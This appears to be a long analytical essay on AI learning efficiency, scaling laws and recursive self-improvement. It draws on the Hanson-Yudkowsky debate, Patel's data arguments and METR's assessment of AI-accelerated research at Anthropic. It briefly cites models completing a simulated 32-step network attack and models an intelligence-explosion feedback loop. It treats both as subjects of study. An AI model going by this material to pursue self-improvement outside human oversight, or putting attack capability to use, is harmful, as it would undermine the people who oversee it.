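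Whichever explanation is right, a success weakens one of the two premises of the argument for a limit. If Astra solved the games with rules of thumb, then learning an unfamiliar game from scratch doesn't require a world model, which leaves fewer problems that do. If Astra built a model of each game, then a system that learned by association has acquired the ability to build world models. Sceptics have a stronger argument that success depends on plentiful practice with similar tasks, and that the hardest problems are the ones for which no such practice exists. The Witness results give this argument some support.

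LeCun could also reply that the success of current systems proves his point. He usually claims that "just" scaling language models will not be enough, and current systems also have reinforcement learning, tools and managed memory. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) called his view of scaling more or less a consensus in January. But this version of his claim is about how developers will reach superintelligence, and it gives no reason to think that they won't.

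Semafor's columnist thought it hardly matters whether language models are the path to superintelligence, since companies need them anyway. A similar point applies to risk. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Defenders of a real network face the same problem whether such a system uses an internal model of the network or a very large number of learned associations. The difference matters when the defenders change something, because a system that relies on learned associations should then be easier to stop.

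## How quickly can machines learn associations?

Machines can practice much faster than people. A language model can go through more words in a couple of months than a hundred thousand people hear and read while growing up, so it may not matter much that it learns less from each sentence than a child does. On this view, a machine without a world model can compensate for its lack of understanding by learning from far more examples.

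### Content and architecture

The argument goes back to a dispute over what intelligence is made of. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought intelligence was mostly content, a large stock of knowledge, routines and strategies, while Yudkowsky thought it depended mostly on architecture, a few deep insights into how to learn and reason.

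Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from Douglas Lenat's career. In the 1980s Lenat wrote EURISKO, which Yudkowsky thought might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat then turned to Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wasting his life on it, but Hanson found his reasons plausible. Lenat believed that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, so people should type in knowledge until the systems knew enough to read and ask questions for themselves.

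In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson granted that the right architecture could eventually reach human-level intelligence from raw data. But he called it fantasy to think this could happen in a reasonable time, compared with using the content that human minds already hold. He didn't count the internet as usable content, because a system has to know how to parse text before it can reason with it. Yudkowsky expected an AI to start with much less built-in knowledge than a baby and to acquire the rest as it ran. Another participant pointed out that people acquire information far faster than evolution does, and clever people faster than others, so something might be built that acquires it faster still.

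Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of notes on the debate, quotes a reply pointing out that Hanson needed to show both that minds need a lot of content and that there is "no master trick to learning or producing content".

Next-token prediction has turned out to be close to a general-purpose method for learning. A fairly short training program turns raw text into usable knowledge within months, which is roughly what Hanson had called fantasy. But he was right that the result would be mostly content, because the program is tiny compared with the trained network, and most of what the network knows came from human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions, gives Hanson a slight advantage overall, though one reader objected that his view implied deep learning couldn't work at all. Hanson has not changed his mind about content, and AI Impacts' *Conversation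 with Robin Hanson* reports his view that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general.

Hanson's notion of content is broader than association. It covers anything that helps a mind focus its attention well, which could include world models. But if intelligence mostly needs a large stock of content, how fast a machine can acquire one matters a great deal.

### Speed, parallel training and copying

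In an essay from the same book as *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky lists reasons why human civilisation thinks less efficiently than its population suggests. Brains can perform at most about 100 sequential steps per second. People communicate by speech, which carries little information. Every scientist spends years learning what other scientists already know, whereas a computer could copy a mind that had already learned it.

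Machines have three advantages in learning associations quickly, each with its own limits. The simplest is processing speed. A chip performs more than a billion steps a second. It needs many steps to imitate connections that all work at the same time in a brain, but a language model still processes text far faster than any person.

Parallel training lets a network learn from many texts at once. Developers put copies of the network on thousands of chips and give each copy different text. Each copy calculates how its parameters should change to predict its text better. The chips then average these changes and every copy applies the average, so each copy also learns from the text given to the others.

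Since 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, has emphasised the advantage that machines get from copying. People can't exchange the strengths of their neural connections, because no two brains are wired alike, so a teacher has to produce sentences and the pupil has to work out what to change. Copies of a digital network can exchange their parameters directly. A network with 100 billion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 trillion bits, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link would transfer in 16 seconds. Speech carries roughly 40 bits a second, so dictating the same information would take about 1,300 years.

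This works only between networks that are nearly the same. Developers can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their parameters, but usually only if both shared a starting point and the early part of their training. One reader in the discussion of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* called this condition a huge obstacle. Models with different designs generally have to learn from each other's outputs, much as people do. Developers also usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, so if one copy works out something useful during a conversation, the others won't learn it unless the developers add that conversation to later training data or the copy writes it down somewhere the others can read.

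### A lifetime of language in 30 seconds

Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from June 2026, estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. A rough calculation shows how long a machine would take to process as many. It assumes that:

- the network has 100 billion active parameters, meaning parameters that take part in processing each token
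- training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction
- the hardware performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, about what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips manage at 40% of their top speed
- each word is one token, which slightly understates the number of tokens.

Training on the person's 200 million words then requires 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which take 30 seconds. Training on 20 trillion tokens requires 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and takes about 35 days. The machine therefore trains on 100,000 times as much language as an 18-year-old has taken in, in about 1/190 of the time.

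The 30-second network would be very bad at its job, however. A scaling law, which is a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, gives an idea of how bad. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the error due to the network's limited size, and the third is due to limited data. With the constants from that paper, the formula gives an error of 3.7 after 200 million tokens and 1.8 after 20 trillion. A network with an error of 3.7 is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 41 equally likely ones. With an error of 1.8, it is about as uncertain as if it were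 choosing among six.

More chips would not fix this, because learning is partly sequential. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that each new abstraction has to build on earlier ones, so a learner that starts with nothing can't skip steps. Similarly, developers train a model by adjusting its parameters once for each batch of text, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. With batches of 10 million tokens, the person's 200 million words allow only 20 adjustments, while 20 trillion tokens allow 2 million. Extra chips can process larger batches, but beyond some size this hardly helps, because the additional text would mostly produce the same adjustment.

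The essay adds that some conclusions can't be drawn from the data. If someone has three siblings and reveals the sex of two, no amount of thinking will determine the sex of the third. The essay still leaves open the possibility of superintelligence, because a digital system has to go through its slow education only once, and then its developers can copy it.

### Patel on the million-fold gap

Frontier models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so Patel puts the gap between them and people at close to a million-fold. He doubts that models have become much more sample-efficient (better at learning from a given amount of data) in recent years. He thinks they improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. Companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to produce examples, even for skills as specific as turning old documents into polished Word files. A student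 may try a textbook problem once or twice, while reinforcement learning has a model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times.

He supports this by noting that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can train on a model's outputs but can't see its developers' training tricks, so their quick catching up suggests that the data matter more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers can also spread those tricks by changing jobs and publishing papers.

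Patel thinks the method can make economic sense despite that inefficiency. If a person had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, no one would pay for the training. But a trained model can be used in billions of sessions, which spreads the training cost over all of them. In the example above, training took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Running the network takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, so if the training is spread over a billion sessions, it adds as much computation to each session as writing 60,000 tokens. Over 100 billion sessions, it adds as much as writing 600 tokens.

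Networks also look more data-efficient when one of them replaces many human learners. Each person has to learn a language from the beginning, so a million people hear and read about 200 trillion words in total while growing up. A network that learned from 20 trillion tokens and then did the work of a million people would have used about a tenth as much data.

This reasoning applies best to common tasks, because developers can collect examples of them in advance. Patel thinks some jobs, including software engineering, present problems every day that are very different from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote.

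The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Patel that worrying about sample efficiency is like the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of using your strengths. Patel answered that if models are already this useful without learning as efficiently as people, models that did would be "far scarier and wilder". So even someone who thinks the gap is large may not find it reassuring.

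### Would larger models need less data?

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. Patel compares its synapses, the connections between neurons, with the parameters of a frontier model: about 100 trillion against roughly 5 trillion. A model 20 or 100 times larger might learn as efficiently as a person, but Patel says that, according to the Chinchilla formula, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by only about a factor of 10.

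His claim follows from the formula in a few steps. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can increase N by a small percentage and reduce D by the same percentage. If the developer has already found the best division between the two, a small exchange leaves the error unchanged. This requires

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ.

The error from limited size is therefore b/a times the error from limited data, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. With unlimited parameters, the error from limited size disappears. The error from limited data can then grow until it equals the old total, and the network will be no worse than before. If D′ is the smaller amount of data at which this happens, then

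B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ,

which gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at about 0.34 and b at about 0.28, so the data needed falls by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined the same results in 2024 and estimated a at 0.35 and b at 0.37, which gives a factor of about 7. Most of the benefit comes early, as the table shows using the original constants.

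| Increase in parameters | Reduction in data for the same error |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times |
| 1,000 times | 7.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times |

The network in the example used 100,000 times as much language as a person. With unlimited parameters, it would still need about 12,000 times as much.

The derivation is correct, but it is about prediction error, and two readers of Patel's essay questioned whether that is the right thing to measure. One noted that people would be much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so they don't reach the same error from less data. The other said that a small fall in prediction error may bring a large improvement in some ability, including the ability to learn a new task from a few examples. The formula also describes ordinary training, and researchers fitted it to networks much smaller than a frontier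 model, so it is not strong evidence about what would happen if someone trained an enormous network on very little data in some other way.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

The blogger Samuel Knoche thinks that most of the gap has ordinary explanations. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already had nearly two decades of what amounts to pretraining, so it makes little sense to compare those 30 hours with all the driving data that a self-driving system has used.

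Experiments support the idea that people learn quickly because of what they already know. Dubey and colleagues (2018) gave people a simple platform game in which they had to climb ladders, avoid spikes and pick up a key. In other versions, the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't tell what they were for. People finished the original in under two minutes, but they needed more than 20 when the researchers hid the main visual cues together. Many said they had resorted to memorising moves. Disguising the objects made little difference to a reinforcement-learning agent in a related game, because it had no prior knowledge of things like ladders.

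The source of this knowledge is less clear. Evolution may have supplied some of it, but Patel argues that it can't have supplied anything like a trained network, because the genome is far too small. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome is actually under 1 gigabyte, at two bits for each of its 3 billion base pairs, which strengthens his argument. Evolution could still have provided a good learning method and useful drives such as curiosity.

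The senses are another possible source. The optic nerve from each eye has about a million fibres, and each carries about 10 bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the eyes, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits through them, about 15 times the information in a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens. But the raw number of bits explains little, because people born blind, or both deaf and blind, can be as intelligent as anyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, also notes that most sensory input is redundant, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen.

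The small size of some networks explains more of their need for data, at least for driving. Tesla's recent Hardware 4 onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has thousands of times as many synapses, and by the scaling law a smaller network needs more data to reach the same error. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of the existing system EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The network would need over a thousand times as much memory as the car now has.

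EfficientZero V2 is a model-based system that also reanalyzes old experiences as its model improves. Wang and colleagues reported in 2024 that after about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was 2.43 on a scale where 1 is human level. The well-known 2015 system needed 38 days of play per game. But a few huge scores raised EfficientZero V2's average, and people did better on 11 of the 26 games. In one game that requires long exploration, it scored 100 points and people scored about 70,000. It also does much more computation for each experience in exchange for needing less play.

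Developers have so far had little reason to make that trade-off, because text was plentiful. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text, but collecting new text has usually been cheaper. So part of the gap may reflect what developers chose to optimise.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the comparison with a teenager's 30 hours of learning to drive is unfair, but he still thinks the brain can do something that current algorithms can't, even with the same amount of data. If a learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, companies would surely have used it, because that would have been far easier than what they did. He concludes that no such algorithm exists. He also thinks simulated practice should count. The chess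 and Go system AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and that number would still be informative if the system had simulated all but a hundred of them internally.

Knoche agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for training a world model that helps with new tasks, but he doubts they will look very different from existing methods. He also questions whether the approach Byrnes describes would have been easier, partly because the resulting system would not fit in a car. They therefore disagree mostly about how much is left to discover. Byrnes suspects that a single gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system with the right algorithm, while Knoche expects that greater sample efficiency will usually require more computation.

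Much of the dispute depends on whether "learning" means learning during training or during use. A language model can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in its prompt. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median successful player, although practice on similar games may have helped. This result came three months after Patel's essay and is hard to reconcile with the idea that current systems learn inefficiently in every sense. His claim is much stronger for skills that developers have to train into the model's parameters.

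Gwern proposes that the gap comes from how developers train networks. Gwern notes that networks seem to learn about as well as people from small amounts of data in fair comparisons, but still need a lot of pretraining. Gwern's explanation is that the brain uses a huge number of connections for very little data, and makes large, unstable changes that prevent it from memorising details. To imitate this, developers would train a network of several trillion parameters for relatively few steps on a small, varied and carefully filtered dataset, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises very high. The network would do badly for most of its training and then, if the idea is right, jump to a solution that generalises much better.

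This would explain why people forget most of what they read but rarely make the bizarre mistakes that language models make. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes itself as speculative, and it proposes an experiment but reports no results. If the experiment worked, the factor of 8.5 would no longer apply, because that figure comes from networks trained in the ordinary way.

### Facts that models learn in only one direction

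A machine may also learn an association quickly but fail to use it in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained language models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then complete sentences that began with the name, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

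A pure association would look like this. Training made the second half of the sentence more likely after the first half, but not the reverse. People have a milder version of the same problem, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards. But a person who understands the sentence about Hawthorne knows that it answers both questions.

The problem is limited to facts stored in the model's parameters. Berglund and colleagues note that a model can draw the reverse conclusion when the sentence is in its prompt, so a model that searches for the relevant page and reads it can avoid the problem. Golovneva and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced it by training models on text presented backwards as well as forwards. These remedies make the failure matter less in practice for the models of 2026, though the second works by teaching the reverse direction as a separate association.

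Language models also need to see a new fact phrased in several ways before they can reliably answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small language models on biographies of invented people, taught them to answer questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. When each person had a single biography, the models could recite it but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with the wording and order of facts varied, the models answered more than 95% correctly. Repeating a single biography many times did not have the same effect.

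When someone has written the facts down, the speed of machines can usually make up for inefficient learning. Suppose a model needs 1,000 paraphrases of a 1,000-token document before it can use the facts in it. The hardware in the example would train on those million tokens in 0.15 seconds, and other language models can write the paraphrases. In a related method, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to the ones they already had, then added these to the training data. This produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have produced.

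### How much one attempt teaches

Reinforcement learning has a less convenient limit. When a program marks an attempt only as right or wrong, the result provides at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where p is the model's chance of success. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time and 0.01 bits when it succeeds 0.1% of the time. An attempt may run to 10,000 tokens. A text of that length would provide about 27,000 bits at the larger network's error rate of 1.8, although much of this information concerns the choice of words and is of little use.

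The limit is most severe for the hardest problems. If a model never succeeds, every attempt has the same result and the model learns nothing. Patel uses this to explain why developers still need human experts, whose examples raise the chance of success enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

Reinforcement learning works despite this because the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. When its answers to mathematics problems are marked right or wrong, it learns which of the methods it already knows tend to succeed. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, found that reinforcement learning worked as well when the researchers trained only a small add-on to the network as when they trained all of it. This is what one would expect if there is little new information to store.

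Models can learn more from each attempt if developers give partial credit or have a stronger model assess every token. A learner with a good world model could learn even more by working out why an attempt failed, as a cook whose sauce burns knows that the pan was too hot. A language model can do this within an attempt when it reads an error message, but most of that insight is lost if its parameters are updated using only the final score.

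### How much a network can store

Networks can also store only a limited number of associations. In a 2024 paper, *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many invented facts small language models could store and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter. The models reached this limit only after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures they stored about half as much. Morris and colleagues (2025) used random data and a different method, and estimated a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

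At these rates, the network with 100 billion parameters can store between 200 and 360 billion bits. That is more than enough for the factual knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate at less than 14 billion bits. But the example's 20 trillion training tokens contain about 53 trillion bits, so the network can store less than 1% of them. It has to discard most of this information or find regularities that make many details predictable at once, which again favours something like a world model.

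The town with 100 intersections illustrates how much a network could learn through speed and storage alone, without such regularities. Suppose the network has to memorise the first turn of every trip for every combination of street closures. Each turn takes one byte to store, at 2 bits per parameter, and the network reads it 1,000 times, each time in a 10-token sentence. The last column gives the training time on the same hardware as before.

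| Streets closed | Turns to memorise | Parameters needed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 159 million | 640 million | 25 minutes |
| Three | 9.5 billion | 38 billion | 62 days |
| Four | 419 billion | 1.7 trillion | 330 years |
| Five | 15 trillion | 59 trillion | 410,000 years |

The time rises so steeply because each extra closure increases both the number of facts and the size of the network needed to process them. With 100 times as much hardware, the network could learn the turns for four closures in just over three years, but five would still take more than 4,000 years. No well-designed network would learn this way, since even crude heuristics would remove most of the memorising. But when a task does consist of unrelated cases, a machine's enormous speed advantage lets it handle only one or two more closures, while the driver with a map still needs 180 entries.

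## How much does recursive self-improvement speed up capability gains?

Faster chips let a machine process its training data sooner, but they don't improve the way it learns. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, would also improve the way machines learn, and each improvement would help researchers find the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of this idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

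Good's argument explains why each generation might be better than the last, but not how long each would take to build. If improvements become harder to find, the machines may need all their extra ability just to keep improving at the same pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and adds that a shortage of some other input, such as computing power, could also stall progress.

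### A model of the feedback loop

A simple model shows when the gains speed up and when they slow down. Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and its AI systems do all of its research. Software efficiency doubles when the software can reach the same capability with half the computation. Assume that research effort is proportional to software efficiency, because better software gets more work out of the same chips. The returns parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

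To double its software once, the company must multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI systems are also working twice as fast as they were one doubling earlier, so the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The table starts from a first doubling of six months.

| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
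|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 510 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | about 3 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | about 20 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. With r = 2, the company would therefore make somewhat more progress in 20 months than was made in those seven years.

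With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would take only about 20 months. No real company could do this, because experiments take time to run and software can't become infinitely efficient. So the model is useful for the first several doublings, but not for predicting where progress would stop.

### Estimates of r

If software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take software efficiency to have tripled each year, and assume that research effort, meaning staff and experimental computing together, also tripled. On those figures r is 1, which is the borderline.

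But the estimates of software progress that they list vary widely. One is that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is included, which would make r about 2.1. Another is that it improves only 1.5-fold a year for small training runs, which would make r about 0.4. The measure of effort is also doubtful. AI companies borrow ideas from universities, where research has probably grown more slowly than at the companies. Counting university research would lower the measured growth rate of effort and raise r.

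In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a central value of 1.2. They started from the history of software progress in fields such as computer vision and used their judgement to adjust for differences between human and automated research. Estimates of r based on the number of published papers also tend to have central values above 1, with a wide margin of error on both sides. We can't yet tell from the field's history whether progress would speed up or slow down.

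### How fixed computing power slows the loop

The model assumed that doubling the software doubles the research effort. But researchers also need chips for experiments, and better software doesn't add any. If each doubling of software brings only s doublings of research effort, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the one before. Progress then speeds up by itself only if r × s is greater than 1. Some authors combine r and s into a single r and say that limited computing power lowers it.

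Company spending gives a rough value for s. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. Economists often use an input's share of total cost to measure how much output depends on it. By that measure, doubling research labour with the same chips multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), or 1.26, so s is about a third. With r = 1.2, the first three doublings would take 6, 8.5 and 12 months. Even with r = 2, they would take 6, 6.7 and 7.6 months.

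A bottleneck of this size would still allow a big jump in speed when AI systems first take over research. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, assumes such a jump. A commenter on Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, who defends the possibility of an explosion, summarises the scenario's figures. Fully automated researchers running on a fifth of a company's chips would do the work of about 8 million people, but would make progress only about 25 times faster. If the company started with 1,000 researchers, its labour would have grown 8,000-fold, and the cube root of 8,000 is 20. The scenario is therefore roughly consistent with s being a third, and its speedup comes from the increase in labour.

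The true value of s could be higher if automated researchers choose experiments better, stop failing ones early, or learn more from small ones. It could be lower if every new idea needs its own large experiment, because extra researchers would then mostly wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate how well labour can replace computing, and they describe it as inconclusive.

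### Advances that need larger training runs

Some software advances may help only when computing power is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year in the largest runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones. They illustrate the possible consequences with an extreme case,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training computation. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A any further achieves nothing until the company gets more chips.

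They also suggest in reply that companies may have found advances that suit large training runs because their computing power was growing every year, which made such advances worth looking for. A company with a fixed stock of chips would look for different advances, as university researchers with small budgets already do.

A temporary burst of progress is also possible. If training has two steps that take equal time, and AI systems can speed up only one of them, then even making that step instantaneous would only double the overall speed. Some improvements also have a built-in limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

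Some experimental evidence suggests that automated research runs out of easy gains. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and its contributors have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that each further 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version. Cunningham and colleagues say the models found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, much sooner than people's.

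Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such a system to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones. The contest was a hard test because people had already found most of the easy improvements. The result also applies only to the models METR tested, and a better model might find harder improvements.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms companies could measure, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points double the company's research effort, so each point must raise that effort by about 15%.

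They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than that model, and in a 2026 survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the software would raise research effort by just under half. If staff and computing power stayed the same and the first doubling took six months, the next three would take about 8, 11 and 15 months.

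The 9% average for the period is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But the benefit per point has probably been rising. GPT-5's improvement on GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvement on GPT-1. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

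Naam's September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The 9% and 15% figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Both estimates are careful, but they differ too much for either to be a good basis for predicting when the loop will sustain itself, if it ever does.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report about themselves

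Most figures on automated research come from the companies that are automating their own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite several from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The amount of code each engineer added to the company's software rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about how to proceed in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Marcus replied in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog* that Anthropic had only shown faster coding, entirely under human control, and that general intelligence would need new ideas.

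In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" here means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Naam notes that the company's chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none of them autonomously.

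Anthropic also said in September that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with Claude leading 26% of tasks. If all tasks took equally long and Claude did its 26% instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be smaller if Claude leads the easier tasks, or larger if it also speeds up the tasks that people lead.

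OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct it, and they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. Naam points out that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimates that they were 80% reliable on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year.

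This flat trend is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI systems can do alone in a real laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the systems have stopped improving, because researchers may give better models harder tasks. Researchers are also using the systems more. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August.

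Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are the least reliable figures. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample and the wording of its questions.

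### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR reported in January 2026 that the horizon had risen from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025. Among models released since 2024, it doubled every 89 days, although METR later found that it had overestimated the recent horizons by up to 20%.

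The change of pace is evidence of faster progress, but not of recursive self-improvement. Developers also began training models to reason step by step in 2024, when AI systems were doing little research on their own. This training probably explains much of the change.

The measure can no longer show whether the leading models are speeding up. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers any higher value unreliable with its current tasks. The tests contain too few long tasks, so a model that completes nearly all of them might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. METR needs longer tasks, but these are expensive because skilled people have to do them too.

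### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their main result: scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

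METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration, and tentatively estimates that about 80% of it comes from using AI in research. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI assistance, compared with about twice its old pace with it. Most of the help still comes from models that assist human researchers.

Outsiders have little chance to check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

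Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two more reasons for caution: the index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

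METR's result is more recent than Anthropic's September finding and includes unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and to 1.9 once METR added the unreleased models. He accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the pace.

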